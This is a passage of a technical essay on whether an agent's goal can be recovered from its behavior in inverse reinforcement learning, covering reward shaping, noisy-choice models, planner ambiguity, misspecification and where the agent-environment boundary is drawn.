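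The experimenter can't offer all those lotteries. An action's outcomes have the same probabilities every time the agent takes it in a given state, so some lotteries over paths don't correspond to any policy in any environment. The paper gives a counterexample with two states, where only one action, taken in the first state, is ever rewarded. The first reward function gives that action 1 if the agent stays in the first state and 0.5 if it moves to the second. The other reward function gives 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving.

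Shaping and scaling can't turn one of these two rewards into the other. But whatever the transition probabilities, the action's expected reward is between 0.5 and 1 under both, and everything else gives zero reward. So in every environment, it is best under both rewards to take that action as often and as early as possible, and the two rank all policies identically. The experimenter sees only the optimal policies, so they can't distinguish the two rewards. The paper doesn't determine exactly which rewards agree in every environment. For transition rewards, the omnipotent experimenter therefore recovers the reward up to scale, shaping and some further ambiguity that nobody has fully described.

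### Agents that choose better actions more often

An optimal agent never presses the button, but the noisy agents in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* sometimes would. They take an action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is the total value of taking the action and continuing from there, and $\lambda$ sets how random the agent is. If one action is worth $\lambda$ more than another, the agent takes it about 2.7 times as often.

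The observer can work out the differences in $Q$ from these frequencies, but each $Q$ combines an immediate reward with the value of what comes later. In one environment, nothing separates the two. The paper proves that for any values $v(s)$ the observer cares to choose, exactly one reward on states and actions produces both those values and the observed policy $\pi$:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

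$T$ stands for the transition probabilities. The last two terms are potential shaping with potential $-v$, averaged over the possible next states. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. The three rooms have six rewards, one for each action in each room, but the policy gives only three independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each room add up to 1. This leaves three numbers free, which are the values of the rooms.

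The observer can use a second environment to determine them. The agent has the same $f$ in both environments, so the observer can write the formula once for each and set the two expressions equal. This gives one equation for every state and action, with two unknown values per state. One unknown always remains, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's behavior. If no other unknown remains, the paper calls the pair of environments "value-distinguishing", and the observer recovers the reward up to a constant.

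*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this condition into one that a computer can check. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix form of the equations has rank $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. For the three rooms, the rank would have to be 5. With three environments, it would have to be $3|\mathcal{S}| - 1$. If the observer has only estimated the transition probabilities, the test can be unreliable because small errors can change the rank, so the paper gives a separate condition for that case.

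The condition is simpler when the environments differ only in the discount factor, and it is easy to interpret if moves are also certain. Two states are linked if the agent can choose between them from some state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. In the three rooms, the agent can choose between rooms 1 and 2 from room 1, and between rooms 1 and 3 from room 2, so the condition holds. It fails in the environments that pair a with b and isolate c, because no choice there involves c.

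The same condition determines whether a single environment is enough when the reward depends only on the state. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent goes right with odds of 2 to 1 in room 1 and 3 to 1 in room 3. If its reward depends only on the room it is in, its odds in room 2 must be 6 to 1. This is because the log odds in each room are proportional to the difference in value between the two rooms the agent can go to. The difference in value between rooms 1 and 3 is the sum of the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3.

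If the odds in room 2 are 6 to 1, the formula gives a reward that is 0.08 lower in room 2 than in room 1, and 1.01 higher in room 3 than in room 1. If the odds are anything else, no state reward fits, and the observer learns that this class is too narrow for the agent. For an optimal agent that always went right in these same rooms, about 32% of all possible state rewards remained consistent with its behavior.

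These results hold only if the observer knows $\lambda$ in advance and the agent's errors follow the assumed formula. Without $\lambda$, the scale of the rewards is again unknown, because an agent with twice the rewards and twice the randomness behaves identically. Real agents' errors may not follow the formula.

One paper proves that two environments are enough and another proves that no number is, because they allow different reward functions. The result for two environments assumes that both share one reward function, which depends only on the state and action. If the reward may also depend on the next state, shaping can't be detected in any number of environments with the same discount factor, because Skalse and colleagues show that it doesn't affect a noisy agent's policy either.

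Even rewards on states and actions can be impossible to identify if the agent can't influence part of the state. Suppose the state includes the weather. An agent that gets an extra reward of 100 on sunny days behaves just like one that doesn't, because no policy can make sunny days more common. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that no number of experts removes this ambiguity, even if the weather follows a different pattern in each expert's environment.

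The paper also shows that narrowing the class of allowed rewards helps. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, the observer has fewer unknowns to find. If, in addition, no combination of the features gives a constant reward, the observer can recover the reward exactly, rather than only up to a constant. Narrowing the class helps only if the class still contains the agent's real reward.

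Recent work has mostly extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula for tasks with a fixed end, where the policy and the free values may change at each step, and adds assumptions about the reward's sparsity and rank. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. From a single environment, the observer still recovers the reward only up to shaping and changes in situations that have no chance of occurring. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to 2002 work by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, and stresses that richer data from the same environment doesn't help.

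### When the leftover ambiguity matters

Shaping does not affect predictions of what an optimal agent will do. An observer who recovers the shaped rewards for the three rooms will predict the right policy in every environment with the same discount factor. They may still mistake the agent's goal if they read it directly from the shaped rewards, because an agent heading for room 3 would seem to have room 2 as its goal.

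The ambiguity also makes it harder to compare two rewards, for example to check whether a system's behavioral objective matches its base objective. The original and shaped rewards differ by up to 10 on a single move but never lead to different behavior. Two rewards can also be numerically close but favor opposite behavior, such as a tiny reward for going right and an equally tiny one for going left.

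*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore converts rewards to a standard form before comparing them. The conversion removes shaping, redistribution and scale, much as Amin and Singh's canonical form removes scale and the added constant. The paper proves that the resulting distance is small if and only if little can go wrong when optimizing one reward in place of the other. But the guarantee holds only for a given environment and discount factor, so a different environment may need a different comparison.

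Capability robustness concerns how well an agent does on its own behavioral objective, and measuring it requires knowing how much worse other policies are than the optimal one. Optimal behavior in one environment almost never determines even the ranking of those other policies. Shaping preserves the ranking but can change the percentage of the possible reward that an agent collects. For example, an agent that always goes left from room 1 collects 10 out of a possible 18, or 56%. If the potential in room 1 is 8, both totals fall by 8, and the same agent collects 2 out of a possible 10, or 20%. The shortfall is 8 in both cases, so it is a better measure than the percentage, although its size still depends on the reward's units.

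The greatest risk comes from recovering a reward in one environment and relying on it in another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a teacher gives feedback to a system that is learning a reward. Its example has two grids with the same features but different layouts. Teaching in the first grid alone gives a reward that works in both, but even unlimited feedback in the second alone leaves more rewards possible, some of which fail in the first. An observer can therefore learn more from one environment that offers the right choices than from many that don't.

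## Whether the agent must be assumed optimal

Amin and Singh's theorem covers only agents that act optimally in every environment, which no trained system does. This idealization is not harmless, because when the experimenter can run every test, the outcome for a nearly optimal agent is much worse than a reward that is nearly right.

### One mistake in a good record

The agent in the worked example had rewards of 1, 6, 3 and 2 in its four states and acted optimally in all six experiments. Suppose the experimenter runs a seventh that pairs state 3 with state 4, as experiment 1 did, but gives states 1 and 2 no exits. That change doesn't affect the choice between 3 and 4. In experiment 1 the agent moved from 4 to 3, but now it stays wherever it is. This is optimal in state 3 but a mistake in state 4, where at a discount factor of 0.9 the agent gets a total reward of 20 when it could have had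 30.

Ng and Russell's inequality makes no allowance for mistakes. The agent stayed in 3, so $r_3 \ge r_4$, and it stayed in 4, so $r_4 \ge r_3$. The two rewards must be equal. The earlier gambles make this much more damaging than it looks. Write $M$ for the reward of the best state and $m$ for that of the worst. In experiment 5 the agent stayed in state 3 when it could have had a 37.5% chance of the best state, and in experiment 4 it left state 4 for a 25% chance. So

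$$r_3 \ge 0.375M + 0.625m, \qquad r_4 \le 0.25M + 0.75m.$$

If $r_3 = r_4$, the first bound can't exceed the second, which means $M \le m$. The best state is then no better than the worst, so all four rewards are equal and only the trivial reward is left.

In a complete record, one mistake anywhere has this effect. The environments in which the agent acts correctly exclude every nontrivial reward except the real one and its rescaled versions, and the mistake excludes those too. One missing environment doesn't change what the correct choices exclude, because the experimenter can always run a nearly identical gamble. A shorter record may not contain the tests that expose the contradiction, so a mistake may only make two states look equal or give a wrong number, as it did in the binary search without rechecking. More testing of a fallible agent therefore tends to leave the experimenter with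 less information about its goal. The agent ends up with the same objective as the one that chose in a three-way cycle, although it has a clear goal and pursues it nearly all the time.

### An agent that cannot fail

With an unlimited experimenter, every agent is capability robust, because any evidence that an agent failed at an objective is also evidence that it never had that objective. In the seventh experiment, the agent lost 10 out of a possible 30 as measured by the rewards 1, 6, 3 and 2. The definition rules out those rewards because of that loss, and the agent lost nothing by the trivial reward that replaces them.

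The usual measure of such a loss is regret, the gap between the best possible total and the agent's own:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V^*_R(s) - V^\pi_R(s).$$

Capability robustness means roughly that an agent's regret stays small in new conditions. A claim that an agent has it can be false only if the observer has both a reward $R$ and a separate account of how the agent falls short of it.

Inferring the goal only where the agent is competent, as in the small mazes with the green arrow, doesn't provide that account. The observer first has to decide where the agent is competent, and behavior alone doesn't show this. A model that goes to the arrow could be succeeding at reaching arrows or failing at something else.

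### Goals and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe how an agent falls short of optimal using a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy, with all of the agent's errors and biases built in. A planner and a reward $R$ are compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They had in mind a machine that has to learn what a human wants, but their argument applies to any agent with a policy. They assume the observer already knows that policy perfectly, so observing more behavior can't help.

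Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner turns that reward into $\pi$. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its input and always return $\pi$. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this a third kind of unidentifiability, worse than Amin and Singh's representational and experimental kinds. They also use a result about corrupted reward signals to show that any policy a would-be helper adopts has, under some reward, at least half the worst possible regret.

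A planner that ignores rewards and contains the whole policy looks contrived, and the natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. By this measure, contrived pairs do very well. They give three:

- a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 everywhere;
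- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

A short program can apply a planner to a reward to produce the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each contrived pair adds only a few lines to a program for the policy, so its complexity is close to the minimum. A sensible pair must also specify details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Psychologists have found that judgments about what is rational differ between cultures, and that people describe their own values differently when the order of the questions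 changes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a sensible pair contains a lot of information that isn't in the behavior.

The argument that the contrived pairs are simple is close to a proof, provided the programming language makes those few steps short. (The paper acknowledges that one could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code.) The claim that sensible pairs are more complex is a conjecture, and it may be wrong. If the shortest program for someone's behavior works by combining a reward with a planner, the sensible pair might be no more complex than the others. Simplicity still wouldn't select the sensible pair, because the pairs would be tied.

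The three contrived pairs also place the same behavior at opposite extremes of competence. The agent has zero regret in every state under the first two, but under the anti-greedy pair it loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

### Reversing the goal and the planner

An observer with one policy from one environment is far from omnipotent, so perhaps more environments would help. The planner then has to take the environment as an input too. Let $p_{\max}(R, E)$ be the policy with the highest expected total reward in environment $E$, and $p_{\min}(R, E)$ the policy with the lowest. For every environment,

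$$p_{\min}(-R, E) = \arg\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-R(s_t)\big)\Big] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = p_{\max}(R, E).$$

(If several policies are tied, both planners break the tie in the same way.)

In the four-state example, the reversed agent has rewards of −1, −6, −3 and −2 and tries to get the lowest total reward it can. In state 4 it can stay for a total of −20 or move to state 3 for a total of −30, so it moves. In experiment 3 it can stay in state 3 for −3 per step or take a gamble worth −3.5 per step on average, so it gambles. It makes every choice the original agent made, and no further environment could distinguish the two, because the equation holds in every environment.

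The same trick works for a planner that makes mistakes. Given any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that reverses the sign of its input and then does what $p$ does. The pair $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behavior as $(p, R)$, mistakes included, and is nearly as simple, since it adds only two minus signs.

Amin and Singh's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent maximizes its reward. If the experimenter allowed that the agent might instead minimize it, two opposite reward functions would still fit the agent's behavior after every possible test, so the tests can't show whether the agent is seeking its reward or avoiding it.

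The difference matters because Hubinger's definition of intent alignment depends on what would happen if the agent pursued its objective optimally, and the best policy for $R$ is the worst for $-R$. One might argue that if something reliably brings about $R$ in every environment, $R$ is its goal in any useful sense, and nothing in a perfect agent's behavior could refute this. For a fallible agent, the choice of pair also determines which of its actions are mistakes, and so what it would do if it stopped making them. It is sensible to choose the pair in which the agent mostly succeeds, but that is a rule for interpreting behavior, and "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would have to include it.

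Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds cards that only one rare combination can beat, and Bob is betting as if he has it. Calling is right if she wants money and trusts the odds, but it is also right if she wants Bob to win, to flatter him, and trusts his confidence. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. An observer could tell which one she has from the procedure she follows, because one version of Alice estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. Looking inside an agent can therefore distinguish goals that lead to the same action, as long as the observer knows what the internal quantities stand for. In practice, people would work out Alice's goal by watching her play other hands, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this relies on many assumptions about how people think.

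Normative assumptions are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and nobody can learn them from observation alone. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Every practical method of inferring rewards from imperfect behavior includes such assumptions, though some methods require more than others.

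### Noisy choice

The most common assumption is the noisy choice described earlier, with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$. In the seventh experiment, staying in state 4 for one step before moving to state 3 lowers the agent's return by 1. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the agent values each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, it makes this mistake about 27% of the time. Observing the mistake then makes the true rewards somewhat less likely but not impossible, so the record no longer collapses. The formula also determines the sign of the rewards, since the action the agent takes most often must be the best one for it.

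In return, the observer has to assume that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones and that no mistake is more common than the right action. An agent that regularly makes the same mistake violates this assumption, and the observer will take the mistake for a preference.

Economists use the same formula without assuming that the agent makes mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two traditions. In the economic version, the agent always chooses optimally but knows things that the observer doesn't, and these hidden factors add a random amount to the reward of each action. If the amounts follow a particular distribution, called extreme value, the choices have the same probabilities as those of a noisy agent. An agent that stays in state 4 on 27% of occasions may therefore be choosing optimally every time.

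On that reading the agent never fails, so capability robustness is again automatic, even though the data and the fitted reward are the same. A model can predict every choice correctly without showing whether the agent makes mistakes.

That matters little for many applications. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Its designers could check the recommended routes against what travelers do, but nobody can check in the same way whether an inferred objective is the one a system has.

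### Known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, modeled systematic errors instead. They changed one part at a time of the Bellman update, the calculation a planner repeats to work out what each state is worth. An optimistic planner, for example, exaggerates the chance of good outcomes, and a myopic one looks only a few steps ahead. They tested the effects on simulated people because checking an inference requires the true reward function, and an experimenter would already need to know a real person's biases to get theirs.

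Their main finding was that biased behavior can reveal more than optimal behavior. In random environments with 64 candidate rewards, they gave the observer the correct model of the agent, including the strength of its bias. For every bias but one, there was some strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational agent. (The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.)

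In one grid world, a large reward is worth 4 and a nearer one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational agent makes a detour to the large reward in both cases, so an observer can't learn the nearer reward's value from its path. A myopic agent goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead removed only about 0.3% of the observer's uncertainty, while watching one who planned three steps ahead removed about half. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments rational behavior reveals nothing about the reward, while noisy behavior identifies it completely.

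The advantage should be smaller for an omnipotent experimenter, who can build an environment in which an optimal agent has to choose between the relevant states. It also depends on knowing the bias. When the observer treated a systematically biased agent as only noisy, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behavior and keeping the initial probabilities. But in many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still gave better results than assuming noise.

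Learning the biases from data would avoid having to name them in advance. Chan and colleagues report that an earlier attempt by Rohin Shah and others brought very little benefit over assuming noisy choice. Shah's group attributed this to the brittleness of the neural network they used to model the planner. Even a better network would need some starting assumption, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to learned planners too. One method from Shah's group starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behavior.

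### When the model of the agent is wrong

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) formalizes how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. The agent has a true reward $R^*$ and uses a planner $g$, while the observer assumes a planner $f$ and infers a reward $R_H$ that explains the behavior, so that $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to this error if every such $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate consider two standards of equivalence in a single known environment.

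| Assumed planner | Errors tolerated if $R_H$ must have the right optimal policies | Errors tolerated if $R_H$ must rank all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; fails even with no error |
| Noisy, with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$ | Any planner that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest | A wrong $\lambda$ only |
| Maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description known | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

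The assumption in Amin and Singh's theorem is thus the most fragile of the three. The noisy model does much better by the first standard, because its errors can follow almost any pattern as long as the best action remains the most likely.

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor, because potential shaping cancels only at the right one. Skalse and Abate (2023) expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to a nearly correct ranking of policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, when both rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the observer can't guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true reward, unless the agent's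 actions make no difference to what happens. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities.

In the three rooms, for example, suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. The observer could infer the real rewards shaped with a potential of −1,000 in room 2. At the true discount factor, this leaves a bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for each visit to room 2, so the best policy for the inferred reward is to go back and forth between rooms 2 and 3 forever, although the agent settles in room 3.

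Nobody would choose a potential of −1,000 without a reason, so this example shows that the guarantee can fail, not what usually happens. The result also depends on the class of rewards. If rewards depend only on the state, the observer can't add shaping of this kind. In the three rooms, a small error in the discount factor then does little harm, but a large one is still harmful. An agent with a discount factor of 0.4 stays in room 1, and an observer who assumes 0.9 will conclude that room 1 is worth at least 0.9 on the scale from worst to best, when it is worth 0.5. Amin and Singh's gambles avoid the problem because the discount factor cancels.

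Small errors in the observed policy are just as troublesome. Skalse and Abate prove that for any planner whose policy changes smoothly with the reward, two almost identical policies can come from almost opposite rewards. For example, two rewards may consist almost entirely of shaping, but one slightly favors going right and the other slightly favors going left. A noisy agent with either reward acts nearly at random, so a slight error in measuring its choices is enough to make an observer mistake one reward for the other.

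### Allowing a stated margin of error

An observer can also limit the size of the mistakes without modeling them. Kim and colleagues do this by declaring how far each of their imperfect demonstrators may fall short of optimal. They prove that the observer can recover the right set of rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that each seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's behavior. They also construct cases in which a standard noisy-choice method stays wrong by a fixed amount, while their own error bound becomes arbitrarily small.

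A margin would prevent the collapse in the seventh experiment. The agent's mistake lowers its reward by 1 per step, which is 0.2 on the scale from worst to best. If the experimenter allows a shortfall of 0.2 per step, the true rewards are not ruled out. But the margin also makes every other choice less informative. State 3, with a true value of 0.4, could now be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, and state 4 anywhere from 0 to 0.4, so even unlimited gambles no longer show which of the two the agent prefers.

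Someone also has to set the margin. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits are generous enough not to exclude the rewards they want to recover. A supervisor who knows the task could supply such limits for people operating a robot, but when a trained system's objective is unknown, nobody can say how far the system falls short without first specifying that objective.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take in new conditions when its internal model of the world is unknown, allowing for everything its behavior leaves open. An observer can put limits on those actions without settling on one objective.

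## Whether the same agent can be placed in every environment

Amin and Singh's experimenter changes the environment between tests but keeps the agent the same. This is possible only if there is a boundary between agent and environment that stays fixed even when everything in the environment changes. The participant who doubted Harris's first version, Jack Koch, did so for this reason.

### The argument over the boundary

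Koch held that an agent cannot exist without its environment. He argued that a body's atoms are entangled with everything around them, so they cannot be moved into another world. In his view, people draw the line between agent and environment in their own picture of things, and the two "can only exist in a map, not the territory". He added that anyone who asks what "I" am optimizing for will have a hard time saying where "I" stops. He thought that no objective could then be an invariant of an agent across every environment, and that claims about objectives should cover only a perturbation set. He called this a strong intuition and said he knew of no formal proof.

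Harris agreed that every boundary is arbitrary and that only the whole system is fundamentally real. But anyone who asks for a mesa-objective has to say whose it is. Definitions also belong to maps, so in his view anyone who tries to define a mesa-objective has already accepted some map. The standard model of reinforcement learning shows that a clean division between policy and transition probabilities is possible, at least in toy worlds. He suggested taking an isolated system, drawing a boundary, working out which objectives fit the part inside, then repeating this with other boundaries to see whether some give results that look more like agency.

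Demski worried that results which depend on a hard boundary between agent and environment are fragile. His example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI assumes that its environment is computable, but AIXI itself is not, so it can't predict its own future actions the way it predicts everything else. It has to plan them separately, which requires an arbitrary finite planning horizon. Demski found this a strange limit for an unbounded intelligence, and saw no reason why a real, finite agent should have the same limit. He accepted that during training, whoever controls the process controls both the agent and its environment, so the two concepts cause no trouble there.

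All three treated the boundary as a human choice, so they disagreed less than the length of the exchange suggests. Harris thought a definition relative to a chosen boundary is worth having. Koch doubted that anyone could draw the boundary clearly enough for the definition to mean much. Demski was willing to assume a boundary but expected theories that rely on it to fail.

Harris seems right about the question "of what?", but his proposal also requires finding the same robot in every environment that physics allows, which is harder than drawing a line around it in one room. At 2,000 degrees the robot melts, and what happens to it there reveals nothing about its goals. A trained network is a better case, because anyone can copy its parameters exactly and run them on any input. Koch's difficulty returns when the system also has a memory, tools or a filter on its outputs.

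A more general version of the dispute has since appeared in print. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent depends on four choices: a boundary, a set of causal variables, a principle for deciding when a system is really pursuing a goal, and a rule for which changes count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The objection does little to weaken Harris's position, because once two observers agree on a boundary, what the part inside it does is a matter of fact.

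Experimenters do have to agree on where the agent ends and the environment begins, though, because the objective they infer can depend on it. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) points out that a step that processes information between the world and a learning algorithm can count as part of either the agent or the environment, and that the optimal values generally differ between the two. Suppose a robot in the three rooms has a controller with rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and a safety device that cancels any move into room 3. If the device counts as part of the environment, the experimenter can remove it, test the controller and recover (0.5, 0, 1).

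If the device counts as part of the robot, the experimenter has to leave it in place. When the experimenter pairs room 1 with room 3, the robot stays in room 3 because the controller prefers it, and stays in room 1 because the device cancels the move, so $r_1 = r_3$. Pairing room 2 with room 3 gives $r_2 = r_3$ in the same way. Only the trivial reward remains, so the robot as a whole has no goal, even though its controller has one.

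### What a perturbation set avoids

Koch took the idea of a perturbation set from research on robustness, where designers look for the policy whose worst result over a set of environments is as good as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_{E \in \mathcal{D}} V_E(\pi).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the perturbation set and $V_E(\pi)$ is how well the policy $\pi$ does in environment $E$. Koch borrowed the set but not the worst-case rule. For a maze robot, the set might contain every arrangement of walls at room temperature. The boundary then has to hold only across those mazes, so there is no need to define the robot's objective at 2,000 degrees.

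Using a perturbation set addresses the worry about extreme environments but not the worry about maps. The environments in the set have to surround something, so the claim still needs a boundary between the agent and its environment. Limiting the set also limits the claim, which is why Demski distrusted such sets. He thought strong guarantees would need worst-case reasoning about arbitrary environments, since nobody can check them all in detail, and he saw perturbation sets as a way to make the problem more manageable by accepting a weaker guarantee.

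A perturbation set is therefore enough for reporting what a system has been doing in known conditions, and using one overstates the evidence less. But it supports predictions only about conditions that resemble those in the set.

### When a state counts as the same

The assumption that a state keeps its reward in every environment seems harmless in Amin and Singh's simulations, where the states are the squares of a 10-by-10 grid. They suggest picturing the agent as a mouse and the rewards as food pellets or shiny objects. Moving the walls wouldn't change how much the mouse values a pellet.

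The agent that learned to go to red doors is a harder case. Suppose the experimenter's list has one state for "at a door" and one for "at another object". The agent prefers the door when doors are red, but prefers the object when doors are blue and the object is red. Inferring rewards from both choices gives the two states equal reward, so the agent appears to have no goal. Its goal is easy to see if the list also includes color.

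Adding every detail to the list doesn't solve the problem. If room 3 with an exit and room 3 without one are different states, a test in one shows nothing about the reward in the other. If every detail counts, no state appears in two environments, and a second experiment can't narrow down what the first left open. The experimenter has to choose a list detailed enough to include what the agent cares about but coarse enough for states to recur across environments, which requires some idea of the agent's goal before the tests start.

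The agent also needs a way to find out which environment it is in. The theorem lets an agent act differently in the same state of two environments because its actions have different consequences. A mouse can learn about a new maze by exploring it, but a network with fixed parameters responds only to its inputs, so some input has to indicate the environment. If that input is part of the state, the two states are not the same. If it isn't, the experimenter is assuming that the agent uses the information only to predict consequences and doesn't care about it in itself.

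### An agent that misjudges the odds

Even with a perfect list of states, the agent has to know the transition probabilities of each environment. The agent in the worked example had rewards of 1, 6, 3 and 2, so states 3 and 4 were worth 0.4 and 0.2 on the scale from worst to best. Suppose this agent is pessimistic and, whenever a move involves chance, believes the better outcome is half as likely as it really is.

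The tournaments still give the right answer because they involve no chance. In the gambles, the agent leaves state 3 only if half the real chance of the prize is more than 0.4, which means the real chance must be above 80%. It therefore stays at 50% and 75%, and gambles at 87.5% and 81.25%. After these four tests, the experimenter estimates that the reward of state 3 is between 0.75 and 0.8125. The estimate for state 4 is between 0.375 and 0.4375. Both estimates are about twice the true values, and the experimenter can't detect the error from the record, because an agent with accurate beliefs and rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 would have made the same choices.

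A different gamble exposes the problem. The experimenter gives state 3 no exit and offers the agent in state 4 a 75% chance of state 3, with state 1 otherwise. By the estimates, the gamble is worth about 0.6 and staying about 0.4, so the agent should gamble. The agent thinks that the gamble is worth $0.375 \times 0.4 = 0.15$, which is less than 0.2, so it stays. Writing $M$ and $m$ for the best and worst rewards, the earlier choices require

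$$r_3 \ge 0.75M + 0.25m, \qquad r_4 \le 0.4375M + 0.5625m,$$

while the new one requires $r_4 \ge 0.75\,r_3 + 0.25m$, which is at least $0.5625M + 0.4375m$. All three hold only if $M \le m$, so every reward is equal. With a few tests the experimenter recovers the wrong reward, and with enough tests only the trivial one.

A slight misjudgment does less harm here than in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, whose result about transition probabilities requires rewards that depend on the next state. When rewards depend only on the current state, an agent that underestimates the better outcome by 1% makes state 3 look worth 0.404 instead of 0.4. But an experimenter who can run any test would still find a contradiction somewhere.

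Competence in training doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* describes a medical system that chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned that the first works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. It then treats patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. For these patients, the true rates are 20% and 80%, but another model of the disease fits the training data equally well and gives rates of 80% and 40%. A system that had learned that model would choose the first treatment. An experimenter who assumed that it knew the true rates would conclude that it preferred patients to stay ill.

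### Inferring beliefs together with goals

The obvious fix is to treat the agent's beliefs as unknown too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) tries to estimate the agent's reward, the transition probabilities it believes in, and the real ones together. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) studies people whose actions make sense only under their mistaken beliefs about how a system responds. A standard method learned the wrong rewards from these people when it assumed their beliefs were accurate, but recovered accurate rewards when it used an estimate of what they believed.

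In the example, the switch at 80% shows only that the agent values state 3 as much as a gamble it believes to have some chance $w$ of the prize. The reward could be 0.8 with $w = 0.8$, or 0.4 with $w = 0.4$, or anything between. To separate the reward from the belief, the experimenter needs evidence about the belief that doesn't depend on knowing the reward.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, supply a method for getting it. Their method reverses inverse reinforcement learning by starting from a policy and a known goal and inferring the transition probabilities. They consider agents that accept goals, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, and offer each agent a choice between two incompatible ones. Its choice shows which it is more likely to achieve. The agent needn't be optimal. If it achieves every sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals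 at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would, the estimate $\hat{P}$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error is at most 0.14 for sequences of 51 sub-goals and 0.07 for sequences of 201, if the event's true probability is 50% and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent would. Nothing about the probabilities can be learned from an agent that is only good at getting immediate results. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell at the same rate as the bound, even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals.

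This version recovers the real probabilities because it assumes that the agent does well in the real world. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent instead does well by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, which is what the experimenter needs, with the same error bound. For example, suppose the pessimistic agent believes that a gamble pays 40% of the time, when it really pays 80%. If the experimenter asks it to commit to either at most five prizes in ten tries or more than five, it chooses "at most five". As the experimenter lowers the threshold, the agent changes its answer between four and three, while an accurate agent would change between eight and seven. Once the experimenter knows the agent's beliefs, they can correctly translate the switch at 80% into a reward of 0.4.

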